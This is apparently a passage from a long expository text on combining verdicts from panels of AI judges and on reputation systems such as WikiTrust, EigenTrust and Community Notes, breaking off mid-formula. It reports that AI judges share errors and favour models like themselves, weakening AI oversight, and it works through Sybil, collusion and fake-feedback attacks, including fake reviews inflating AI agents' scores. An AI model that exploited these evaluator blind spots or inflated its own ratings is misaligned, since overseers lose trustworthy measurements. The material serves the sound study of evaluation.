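A verdict alone doesn't show how close the decision was. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so an operator can often see that a judge gave 80% to "A" and 20% to "B". In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) fit their model to these probabilities instead of the verdicts. Their method, BT-σ, uses nearly the same formula, but divides the difference in scores by a number *σ*ₖ for each judge instead of multiplying it by *γ*ₖ, so a small *σ*ₖ means a sharp judge. Because judges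 often favour whichever reply they see first, Qian and colleagues show each pair in both orders and average the results.

The tests of BT-σ used eight small open-weight judges and two datasets that people had already scored. One dataset contains 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, and the other 60 dialogues with six possible replies each. The table gives rank correlations with the human scores, averaged over four aspects of quality such as coherence and fluency.

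| Method | Summaries | Dialogue replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, equal weights | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Bradley–Terry, judges calibrated on human scores | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| BT-σ | 0.505 | 0.598 |

BT-σ did slightly better than a method that used the human scores. But most of the gain over averaging came from fitting a single ranking, and weighting the judges added only about 0.01. On the summaries, the best of the eight judges reached 0.504 alone.

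The weights also reflect a judge's consistency, which is slightly different from its accuracy. A judge is inconsistent if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. On the summaries, a judge's 1/*σ* had a correlation of 0.90 with its freedom from such cycles and 0.72 with its agreement with people. Consistency and accuracy usually go together, since a careless judge tends to contradict itself. But a judge that always prefers the longer reply never produces a cycle, and it will get a high weight if other judges tend to prefer longer replies too.

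When judges give ratings instead of comparisons, they can also differ in severity. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, borrows a model from educational testing for this. The probability that judge *j* gives item *i* a rating of at least *k* is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*α*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ − *β*ⱼₖ))),

where *θ*ᵢ is the quality of the item, *α*ⱼ is the judge's sensitivity to quality, and the thresholds *β*ⱼₖ describe how the judge uses the scale. Take an item of average quality, with *θ* = 0. A lenient judge whose threshold for a 4 is −1 gives it at least a 4 in 73% of cases, and a severe judge whose threshold is 2 does so in 12%. A 4 from the severe judge is therefore much better news.

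This takes five numbers per judge on a five-point scale, compared with 25 for a confusion matrix. The difference matters because sets of outputs with human ratings are often small. Ahn compared AGORA with simple averaging and the Dawid–Skene model, using a panel of five judges, and again measured rank correlation with human ratings.

| Items | Average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.556 |
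| 50 of the summaries | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.550 |
| 360 dialogue replies | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| 50 of the replies | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.696 |
| 19,725 translated passages | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.426 |
| 50 of the passages | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.409 |

AGORA and Dawid–Skene performed equally well with 1,600 summaries. With 50, AGORA kept nearly all of its accuracy, while Dawid–Skene was only slightly more accurate than the plain average.

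AGORA also worked well when the panel included useless judges. When Ahn added as many as eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average's score on the summaries fell from 0.536 to 0.436, while AGORA's stayed between 0.543 and 0.562. However, random judges are the easiest kind to catch because they agree with nobody. An operator can predict whether weighting will help, without human ratings, by measuring how unevenly the judges agree with one another.

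### Shared mistakes

BT-σ, AGORA and the judge-aware ranking all assume that judges err independently once the quality of the outputs is fixed. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 language models and found that their errors were correlated. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, independent errors would match a third of the time. Some wrong options probably tempt people too, but a program that treats agreement as evidence would still give weight to these shared errors.

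Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges favour models whose errors resemble their own. A judge is unlikely to detect a mistake it would have made itself. A panel of similar judges will therefore tend to overrate the same models, and joint inference will wrongly treat their agreement as evidence of accuracy, as with the two websites that republished one feed.

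### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel provides when its members make the same mistakes. The panel had nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

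For each judge, Kohli recorded a 1 for every error and a 0 for every correct answer, then computed the correlation between each of the 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391. A formula that Leslie Kish developed for survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes. The average of *k* quantities with variance *v* and mean correlation *r* has variance

(*v*/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

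and the average of *n* independent quantities has variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 ÷ 4.128 ≈ 2.18.

Nine judges therefore carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones, and five of them already carried as much as 1.96. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/*r*, so even a hundred judges with the same correlation would carry only about as much information as two and a half independent ones.

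All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

Kohli repeated the test on a second set of sentence pairs, on a task of choosing the better of two explanations, and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies. The last column of the table shows a simulation of how well the majority would have done if the judges' errors had been independent. The simulation uses each judge's own error rates and, on the first three tasks, how much people disagreed about the items.

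| Task | Majority | Dawid–Skene | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing an explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

More complex ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Dawid–Skene did best on the explanations, where it recovered 0.8 of the 7.6 points lost to shared errors, or about 11%. On the first set of sentence pairs, it did worse than a plain majority vote. Weighting each judge by its measured accuracy, which requires the correct answers, gained 0.2 points on those pairs and nothing on the other tasks.

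The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair, because an operator without an answer key wouldn't have known which judge to pick. The best was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the first set, so the majority vote beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average. A panel can also beat its best member. Ahn used human ratings to pick the five judges that agreed best with people, and AGORA's combination of the five beat the best of them by 0.015 to 0.046 in rank correlation.

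Ambiguous sentence pairs can't explain much of the result, even if there are many of them. It is harsh to call all nine judges wrong when they and 40 of the hundred people read a sentence one way and 45 people read it another. But the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and it was worth 1.99 on RewardBench, whose correct answers don't depend on a vote of this kind.

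Choosing judges from different companies didn't solve the problem either. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers was worth 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456. By contrast, Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were worth about 5.8 independent ones.

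The effective number of votes is a useful warning, but it doesn't show how often all the judges are wrong together or how often the majority is right. Take three judges who are each wrong on half of all items, with no correlation between any two judges' errors. The formula gives three effective votes in each of the following cases. If the errors are fully independent, all three judges are wrong on one item in eight, and the majority is right on 50% of items. If either exactly one judge is wrong or all three are, with those four possibilities equally likely, all three are wrong on one item in four, and the majority is right on 75%. If either no judge or exactly two are wrong, again with four equally likely possibilities, the three are never all wrong together, but the majority is right on only 25%. An operator with some checked answers should therefore count the unanimous errors directly.

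### Modelling the dependence

If independence is the false assumption, the natural response is a model without it. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, take one from physics, where the Ising model describes how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Let *x*ⱼ be 1 if judge *j* says yes and 0 if it says no. When the true answer is *y*, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

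exp( Σⱼ *h*ⱼ *x*ⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *W*ⱼₖ *x*ⱼ*x*ₖ ),

where the values of *h* and *W* can depend on *y*. The number *h*ⱼ describes how readily judge *j* says yes, and *W*ⱼₖ is positive if judges *j* and *k* say yes together more often than their separate habits would imply. With every *W* at zero, this is the Dawid–Skene model for yes-or-no items. If the *W*s are the same whatever the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for the dependence between judges. If they differ, the pattern of agreement is itself evidence about the answer.

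The paper's main theorem shows how strong that evidence can be. If each judge says yes to exactly half of the correct outputs and half of the incorrect ones, a single vote carries no information. But the votes may still split roughly evenly on incorrect outputs, while on correct outputs a large majority votes the same way, yes or no equally often. A method that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, however many judges there are, while the error rate of a method that uses the size of the majority falls to zero as the panel grows. A second theorem shows that a gap between the two methods can remain even when every judge is somewhat better than chance.

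The theorems assume that somebody already knows what herding means. In the first case, the votes alone would show that some outputs cause herding and others don't, but not which group is correct. Balasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet extended the theory to a program that must estimate *h* and *W* from the votes.

In their small worked example with three judges, assuming independence lowers accuracy only from about 86% to 84% over all eight possible vote patterns. For one pattern, it gives a 96.8% probability of yes when the correct figure is 3.8%, but that pattern occurs on only about one item in 400.

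The gains were larger on real data, where six judges decided whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is factually correct.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same *W* for both answers | Ising, separate *W*s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

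An improvement of seven or eight points over the weighted vote is far more than Kohli recovered with older methods. But Balasubramanian and colleagues adjusted the program's settings by hand "for best performance". If they measured performance against the correct labels, an operator without labels should expect a smaller improvement. The model also needs a reasonably large panel. Six judges have 64 possible vote patterns, which give 63 independent numbers for estimating 43 unknowns. Three judges give only seven numbers for 13 unknowns, too few to determine them.

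*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of shared mistakes instead of linking judges pair by pair. A *confounder* is anything other than quality that sways several judges, such as reply length. CARE first finds which judges' scores remain related after allowing for all the other judges. It then splits these relations into a few direct links between particular judges and a few hidden factors that influence many judges. It takes the strongest hidden factor to be quality and treats the rest as confounders. A second version, CARE-Tensor, is for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It uses the direct links to sort the judges into three groups that should be independent once the hidden factors are fixed. It then works from the joint pattern of the three groups' scores, much as three contributors' accuracies could be calculated from their three agreement rates.

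Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 small AI judges. It had the lowest average error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores. The paper's headline figure, a 26.8% reduction in error, compares CARE with majority voting on one dataset. Compared with a plain average on the same dataset, the reduction is 9%, and across all six datasets it averages 17%.

The other six benchmarks used yes-or-no verdicts or preferences, and on five of them at least one version of CARE beat every rival. But the two versions often gave different results. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, majority voting 62.6% and the first version of CARE 54.3%. An operator with no labels can't tell which version to trust. Ahn's tests used ratings and the first version of CARE, which beat the plain average on all three full datasets but lost to Dawid–Skene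 on each of them.

CARE-Tensor removed some shared mistakes completely. Some judges accept an empty answer, one that contains only a phrase such as "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted that phrase 67% of the time, and CARE-Tensor never did. But CARE-Tensor still accepted four of the other five empty answers in the test between 37% and 50% of the time.

### What the scores alone can separate

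A little algebra shows when a method like CARE can work. Suppose judge *j*'s score is

*a*ⱼ*Q* + *b*ⱼ*C* + noise,

where *Q* is the quality of a reply and *C* its length, both scaled to have a variance of 1 and unrelated to each other. If the noise is independent, the covariance between the scores of judges *j* and *k* is

*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ + *b*ⱼ*b*ₖ.

Now suppose that length affects every judge's scores in proportion to that judge's sensitivity to quality, so that *b*ⱼ = *c* × *a*ⱼ with the same *c* for all. The covariance becomes (1 + *c*²)*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ, which has the same form as the covariance produced by a single hidden factor. The program therefore finds one factor, a blend of quality and length, and reports it as quality. It can separate the two only if some judges give length more weight, relative to quality, than others do.

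The mathematical guarantee for the first version of CARE also requires, roughly, that the products *a*ⱼ*b*ⱼ add up to zero. If every judge rewards quality, this means that some judges must prefer longer replies and others shorter ones. The guarantee tolerates small departures from this condition, but the departure is large if nearly all judges prefer longer replies. And if length affects the scores more than quality does, the strongest factor is length. When this is a risk, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the right factor, which reintroduces an external check.

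Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as the older methods, but did not test this. The argument rests on the finding that judges from the same developer are only slightly more correlated than others, and a confounder such as length need not affect judges according to their developer. Kohli's own data leave some room for improvement. On the first set of sentence pairs, the majority was wrong on 28% of items and all nine judges were wrong on 5.1%, so on 23% the majority was wrong but at least one judge was right. However, with nine judges and three options, at least one will often be right by chance. No method that picks one of the judges' answers can succeed on the 5.1% that all nine got wrong.

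Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how likely a panel's verdict is to be wrong, without changing the verdict. Their risk score, SCUR, rises when the panel is split and when a judge's confidence differs from what the other judges' verdicts predict. Where the data allow, it also rises when verdicts change after someone swaps the order of the two replies or rewords the grading instructions. Unlike the other signals, a changed verdict reveals a mistake without an answer key, even if all the judges change together, because the better reply is still better when it comes second.

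On Chatbot Arena, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human vote on 34.3% of items. The rate was 19.5% in the half of items that SCUR rated least risky, and 22.2% in the half rated least risky by the best of four simpler uncertainty measures. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the error rate was 23.0% overall, 6.2% in SCUR's least risky half, and 7.9% in that of the best simpler measure. So most of the benefit comes from detecting hesitation or disagreement, which doesn't help when every judge confidently makes the same mistake.

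Swapping the order of two replies can't expose a preference for length, because the longer reply is still longer. An operator can test for other biases by changing a reply in a way that shouldn't affect its quality. Zhao and colleagues tested replies with a fake citation added, which changed the panel's plain average by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale and CARE's score by 0.23. Such tests don't require anyone to grade the replies, but somebody has to think of the bias first and be sure that the change doesn't affect quality.

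### Choosing between research proposals

On most of the tasks so far, the typical judge is clearly better than chance, but this may not be true of judging research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the score from random guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 60% is just under two standard errors above chance. The top score among several models also tends to overstate how good that model is.

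Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*) and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A score slightly below half is probably bad luck rather than a reason to reverse the model's choices, since scores from about 40% to 60% are within two standard errors of chance.

If nine judges were each right 60% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 73% of the time, close to the human figure. If their errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the nine would be equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes, and even a majority of three independent judges would be right only 65% of the time. Joint inference would have little signal to use, because the amount of data it needs rises steeply as contributors' accuracy approaches chance.

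An operator without labels could still check whether the judges were guessing independently, because two judges doing so would agree on about half the pairs. Higher agreement would be hard to interpret, since it could come from a shared preference for, say, confident writing or familiar topics.

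## Reputation from mutual ratings and surviving edits

Reputation systems score contributors only by how other people treat them and their work, for example whether editors keep their changes or buyers praise them. Unlike joint inference, they don't assume that every item has a correct answer. The operator doesn't have to define a good article or an honest seller, so such a system can rank almost anything. But its scores are connected to correctness only through other people's judgments, so they depend on what those people know and whether they are really different people rather than one person using several accounts.

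### WikiTrust

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) sets out the original version of WikiTrust, the Wikipedia system that Adler and colleagues describe alongside Crowdsensus. Authors gain reputation when later editors keep their changes and lose it when later editors undo them, so nobody has to enter ratings.

To score an edit, the program compares three versions of the article: the one before the edit, the one after it, and a later one by somebody else. The distance *d* between two versions is roughly the number of words that someone would have to insert, delete or move to turn one into the other, with a replaced word counting as half. The quality of the edit is

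[*d*(before, later) − *d*(after, later)] ÷ *d*(before, after),

which is how much closer the edit brought the article to its later form, divided by the size of the edit.

If someone adds a 100-word paragraph and the next editor keeps it, the quality is (100 − 0)/100 = 1. If the next editor deletes it, the quality is (0 − 100)/100 = −1. If the next editor rewrites the paragraph from scratch at the same length, the quality is (100 − 50)/100 = 0.5, so the author gets some credit even though none of the words survive.

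Cutting the paragraph to 40 words would give it a quality of −0.2, which seems harsh. The program therefore multiplies the first distance by 2.2, which raises the quality to 0.28 and makes it negative only if fewer than about 31 of the 100 words survive. But the program then multiplies negative results by 19. For an edit that only rearranges existing text, one reversal lowers the contributor's reputation about as much as nine fully kept edits of the same size raise it. New text gets extra credit for the share of its words that survive in each of up to ten later versions. Adler and de Alfaro found these settings by an automated search on the Italian Wikipedia and then tested them on the French one.

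A later editor's verdict counts in proportion to ln(1 + *R*), where *R* is that editor's own reputation. New accounts start with a reputation of 0.1 and the maximum is 22,026, so a top editor's verdict has about 105 times the weight of a newcomer's. Without the logarithm, the ratio would be about 220,000. The weighting also lets experienced editors remove spam safely, because a spammer who undoes the removal does little harm to their reputation.

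Anonymous editors stay at 0.1 permanently. The starting score has to be close to the bottom, because otherwise anyone with a worse score could raise it by registering again under a new name. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, count such fresh starts among the main threats to reputation systems. But the low starting score also means that WikiTrust cannot distinguish a promising newcomer from a proven vandal.

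### Predicting deletions

Adler and de Alfaro tested whether an author's reputation at the time of an edit predicted how later editors treated that edit. They called an edit short-lived if its average quality over the next three versions was −0.8 or lower, and new text short-lived if at most 20% of it typically survived from one version to the next. Low-reputation authors were in the bottom fifth of the logarithmic reputation scale, with up to about six points. The figures are for registered authors on the French Wikipedia and count words rather than separate edits.

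| | Edits | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived share, all authors | 5.7% | 1.3% |
| Short-lived share, low-reputation authors | 23.9% | 5.8% |
| Share of all short-lived work that came from low-reputation authors | 32.2% | 37.8% |

Work by low-reputation authors was more than four times as likely as average to be short-lived. Still, about three quarters of their edits were not short-lived, and authors with better scores made two thirds of the edits that were. When Adler and de Alfaro included anonymous editors, the low-reputation group accounted for 82.9% of short-lived edits. That share mainly reflects anonymous editing, since all anonymous editors have the same score.

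Counting an author's past edits worked almost as well as WikiTrust's reputation score. Among authors with low edit counts, 21.6% of edits were short-lived, compared with 23.9% for WikiTrust's low-reputation group. Adler and de Alfaro argue that an edit count would stop working once editors knew about it, because they would make pointless edits to raise their count. This is plausible, but WikiTrust's score has also been tested only on editors who did not know it existed.

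Wikipedia editors often remove good work for ordinary reasons, such as news going out of date or a paragraph moving to another article. Seven volunteers rated 680 revisions from the Italian Wikipedia as good, neutral or bad. They judged 66% of the short-lived edits by low-reputation authors to be bad, compared with only 16% of those by other authors, 68% of which they judged good. Being reverted is therefore fairly good evidence that a newcomer's edit was bad, but poor evidence when the author is established.

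Survival is also weak evidence that a claim is true unless somebody has checked it. When an editor corrects only a comma, the program treats the recent changes they left alone as approved. Someone who adds a wrong date to an article about a minor railway station could gain credit from ten such editors. On a busy page with knowledgeable readers, a wrong date probably won't last long, so the score should track correctness better there. In a dispute about emphasis, the score mostly measures which side has more persistent editors with high scores.

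### EigenTrust

WikiTrust processes edits in chronological order, whereas EigenTrust calculates everyone's score at once from a table of who trusts whom. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded music and other files from strangers' computers and some strangers supplied fakes.

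Each member counts satisfactory downloads from every other member and subtracts unsatisfactory ones. The program replaces negative totals with zero and then divides by the sum, so that each member has one unit of trust to distribute. If *c*ᵢⱼ is the share that member *i* gives to member *j*, the scores *t* must satisfy

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ.

Trust from a high-scoring member therefore counts for more than trust from a low-scoring one. The scores form the *stationary vector* of the trust table. If someone moved through the network for a long time, choosing each next member with probability equal to the share of trust the current member gives them, each member's score would be the fraction of time spent with that member.

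In a group of three, for example, A and B might each give 0.8 of their trust to the other and 0.2 to C, while C splits trust equally between A and B.

| Trust given by | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The program can start with equal scores of 0.333 and apply the formula repeatedly. C's score goes to 0.133, then 0.173, then 0.165, and settles at 0.167. A direct calculation gives the same result. C's score, *t*, is a fifth of the combined score of A and B. That means *t* = 0.2(1 − *t*), so *t* is one sixth. A and B get 0.417 each.

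These scores have two possible explanations. C may supply bad files, which A and B have noticed. Or A and B may be colluding, praising each other and marking down an honest C. The table is the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the table must give the same scores in both. Nora had the same problem with the two websites, but with answers instead of ratings.

### Trusted starting members

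Kamvar and colleagues break the tie with outside knowledge. They choose a few members whom they have reason to trust, such as the network's designers, and change the formula to

*t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*c*ᵢⱼ + *a p*ⱼ,

where the values of *p* divide one unit of trust among the chosen members and are zero for everyone else. The constant *a* is the weight of that choice. With *a* = 0.2, the scores depend on whom the operator picks.

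| Trusted member | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.310 |
| A | 0.492 | 0.370 | 0.138 |

If A and B are colluding, choosing C as the trusted member helps, but C still comes last because it gives all its trust to A and B. A trusted member needs to be a good judge of others as well as honest.

Colluders do much worse when nobody outside the group trusts them. Suppose A and B trust only each other, while C, the trusted member, and D give all their trust to each other. A and B then lose a fifth of their scores in every round and end with zero. But if C mistakenly gives A a tenth of its trust, A and B end up with 19% of the total score. They pass the trust they receive back and forth, so with *a* = 0.2 their combined score builds up to five times what flows in each round.

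Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with 60 ordinary members, three trusted ones and various numbers of malicious ones. Ordinary members accidentally supplied a bad file 5% of the time. When malicious members made up 40% of the network, always supplied bad files and gave one another high ratings, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Without trusted members, the high mutual ratings strongly raised the malicious members' scores.

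Attackers did better when they supplied some good files. Malicious members who did so half the time could make 28% of all downloads bad. Another strategy used spies, who supplied only good files and gave all their trust to partners who supplied only bad ones. With 500 good uploads, the spies and their partners caused around 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as the first strategy caused with the same number of good uploads. Spies exploit EigenTrust's assumption that people who supply good files also give honest ratings. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't stop a member who hides a virus in one file out of a hundred, since a single complaint barely changes the score.

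EigenTrust uses no outside facts, but the people rating the files can check them, for example by playing a downloaded song to hear whether it is the right one. The simulated honest members recognise bad files, so the algorithm has accurate ratings to spread. Ratings of medical advice are less dependable, because a reader may be very satisfied with a wrong answer. The same caution applies to EigenBench, which uses this kind of calculation to combine AI models' ratings of one another.

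### Personal trust networks

An operator who doesn't want to choose trusted members for everybody can let each user choose their own. In the example, A and C would see different scores, from the rows of the last table where each is the trusted member. Kamvar and colleagues suggest a milder version that mixes the common scores with a user's own experience, so that people can avoid someone who has treated them badly but has a good general reputation.

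A few communities have tried EigenKarma, a personal reputation system for online forums. Upvoting someone adds them to the voter's trust network and extends a little trust to the people that person has upvoted. There is no common score, so a million votes from strangers don't raise a writer's standing with a reader whose network doesn't include those strangers. One drawback is that newcomers whom nobody trusts are hard to discover, and members of a closed circle will mostly see one another's favourites. Someone could also open an account, upvote one person and learn roughly whom that person trusts.

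*MeritRank* (2022) describes how such systems protect against fake accounts. An account gets a positive score only if a chain of trust leads to it from the viewer, so an attacker must first do something useful for a real member. After that, every fake account along the chain can also have a positive score.

A personal score measures standing among the people a user trusts, directly or indirectly. It tracks correctness if the user starts with good judges, but if the user starts with poor ones, it will favor others like them. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* treats the coexistence of incompatible groups as an advantage. Its protocol limits the damage that each malicious user can do to honest ones, and this limit holds for every group of honest users at the same time, even if the groups have conflicting tastes. Because the limit applies to each malicious user separately,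 it offers less protection if one person can create many accounts.

### Fake accounts

In a *Sybil attack*, someone creates many false identities to gain influence. Douceur showed that a network cannot prevent such attacks without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions (summarised in Prost, 2026, *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*).

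EigenTrust has a weakness of this kind because it is designed to give newcomers a chance. If everyone downloaded from the member with the highest score, that member would serve nearly every file and new members would never be picked. The program therefore picks members with probabilities proportional to their scores and reserves 10% of downloads for members with a score of zero. An attacker can fill that group with thousands of new accounts, each of which supplies one bad file and disappears. Kamvar and colleagues propose making accounts harder to create, for example by asking people to read distorted text from an image. That barrier is much lower now that AI models can read images.

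The original WikiTrust formulas are also open to attack. If two new accounts take turns adding 100 words to an article that nobody else edits, one has about 39 points and the other about 1,500 after three edits. The first score is enough to leave the low-reputation group, and the second is almost three quarters of the way up the logarithmic scale. Each account gains reputation because the other leaves its text in place. Later designs based on surviving edits can prevent coordinated accounts from earning anything extra.

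In the example with A, B and C, a single fake account is enough to change the ranking. Suppose C is now the cheat and creates a fake account, and the two accounts give all their trust to each other. The table shows the scores with *a* = 0.2, first for an operator who knows nobody and divides the starting trust equally among all accounts, and then for one who trusts A.

| Starting trust | Fake account? | A | B | C | Fake |
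|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided equally | no | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0.195 | – |
| Divided equally | yes | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.374 | 0.349 |
| All to A | no | 0.492 | 0.370 | 0.138 | – |
| All to A | yes | 0.339 | 0.217 | 0.247 | 0.198 |

With equal starting trust, C moves from last place to first. Trusting A keeps A ahead, but C still overtakes B. C gains partly by passing trust to the fake account instead of to A and B. In simulated attacks on a related method, *Flow-based reputation* (2012) found that having more trusted members made the scores more robust against fake accounts.

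Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no *symmetric* reputation system can prevent such gains, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) report in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of trust and not on who the accounts belong to. An attacker could copy the entire network, with one fake account for every real one and the same trust between them. The fake copy of the most respected member would then be in the same position as the original, so a symmetric system would have to give both the same score. (Steinhardt and colleagues' case for trusted ratings rests on a similar argument.) According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, no symmetric system can protect its rankings even if attackers may add only one account.

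The theorem does not rule out systems that treat some accounts differently from the start, such as those that measure trust from one viewer. In a *maximum-flow* system, trust is like water in pipes. Each pipe's capacity is the amount of trust one member has in another, and a member's score is the largest amount that can flow from the viewer to that member. An attacker can connect fake accounts with enormous pipes, but the pipes from real members to the attacker limit how much trust reaches those accounts.

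*Anduin* (2026) applies this to a marketplace for AI agents. A buyer's trust flows to the sellers that the buyer has paid, from them to their other customers, and from those customers to a new seller. The new seller's score can't exceed the total that the buyer has spent with familiar sellers, however many fake customers the new seller creates. If several new sellers reach this limit, their scores are equal and the system can't rank them.

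Stannat and colleagues point out that under maximum flow, no fake account can outscore the attacker's real one, but a thousand fake accounts can each have a respectable score and use it to obtain services. They say that the method also protects the ranking, but Loiseau disagrees. A small example supports Loiseau if attackers may also withdraw trust. If the viewer trusts an attacker by 3 units and another member by 2, and both pass all of this trust on to Wendy, the attacker's score is 3 and Wendy's is 5. If the attacker then redirects its trust from Wendy to a fake account, Wendy's score falls to 2, below the attacker's 3.

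Prost suggests combining several signals by using the lowest one as the score. An attacker with 0.9 for votes and 0.1 for trust from established members would average 0.5 but score only 0.1. In Prost's simulations, this rule made networks of fake accounts and groups of colluders lose rank once they went beyond small-scale cheating. It also weakened the correlation between rank and quality for honest accounts, as expected, because a good researcher who is weak on one signal, perhaps from being new, is scored on that signal alone.

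### Praise and retaliation in markets

Real people with one account each can distort ratings too. As Kamvar and colleagues describe eBay's system, buyers and sellers rated each other after a sale, and a member's reputation was the sum of their ratings from the last six months. Adler and de Alfaro cite research linking positive feedback to a better chance of completing a sale and to higher prices for sellers.

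According to Prost, an analysis of eBay found that feedback was overwhelmingly positive and largely reciprocal. Kindness may explain some of this, but fear of retaliation also biases public ratings. A buyer who complains about a late parcel risks a complaint in return, so saying nothing is often easier.

Missing ratings can hide large differences between sellers. Suppose that 60% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 10% of dissatisfied ones do. A seller who satisfies 90% of buyers will have 98% positive ratings, and one who satisfies 70% will have 93%. The 20-point difference in satisfaction shrinks to five points in the ratings, and both sellers look excellent. An operator can recover some of the difference by including sales without ratings in the total, because the better seller gets a positive rating on 54% of sales and the worse one on 42%. This works only if the two sellers'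 customers have similar rating habits.

Mutual praise is common outside markets as well. *Excess reciprocity distorts reputation in online social networks* compared real ratings among users of Slashdot, Epinions and Wikipedia with randomised versions that kept each user's reputation but shuffled who rated whom. Users returned positive ratings substantially more often in the real data. Mutual ratings also contributed more to reputation than one-sided ones, while the reverse was true in the randomised versions. Some of these pairs may admire each other's work, but the result held after the researchers accounted for people's tendency to like those with similar tastes.

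Operators can reduce retaliation by publishing both ratings only after both sides have submitted them. On Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, voting down an answer takes one reputation point from the voter, which discourages spite but presumably also some deserved criticism. Neither measure stops sellers from inventing customers, and *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that fake feedback inflates the scores of AI agents in public registries.

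Without such fraud, a market rating measures the satisfaction of the customers who chose to leave a rating. It is accurate about things customers can judge for themselves, such as whether a parcel arrived. They usually can't tell whether the vitamin pills in it contain what the label lists.

### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. Other users rate each note, and a program uses the ratings to select which notes everybody sees. If the program simply counted votes, the larger political side could control which notes were shown. In Asterisk's *The Making of Community Notes*, the designers explain that they wanted notes that people who normally disagree would all find helpful, and that Covid was a good test case.

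As *Community Notes by X* explains, the program records "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. It then looks for numbers that explain the ratings as a sum of four terms. The predicted rating by user *u* of note *n* is

*μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

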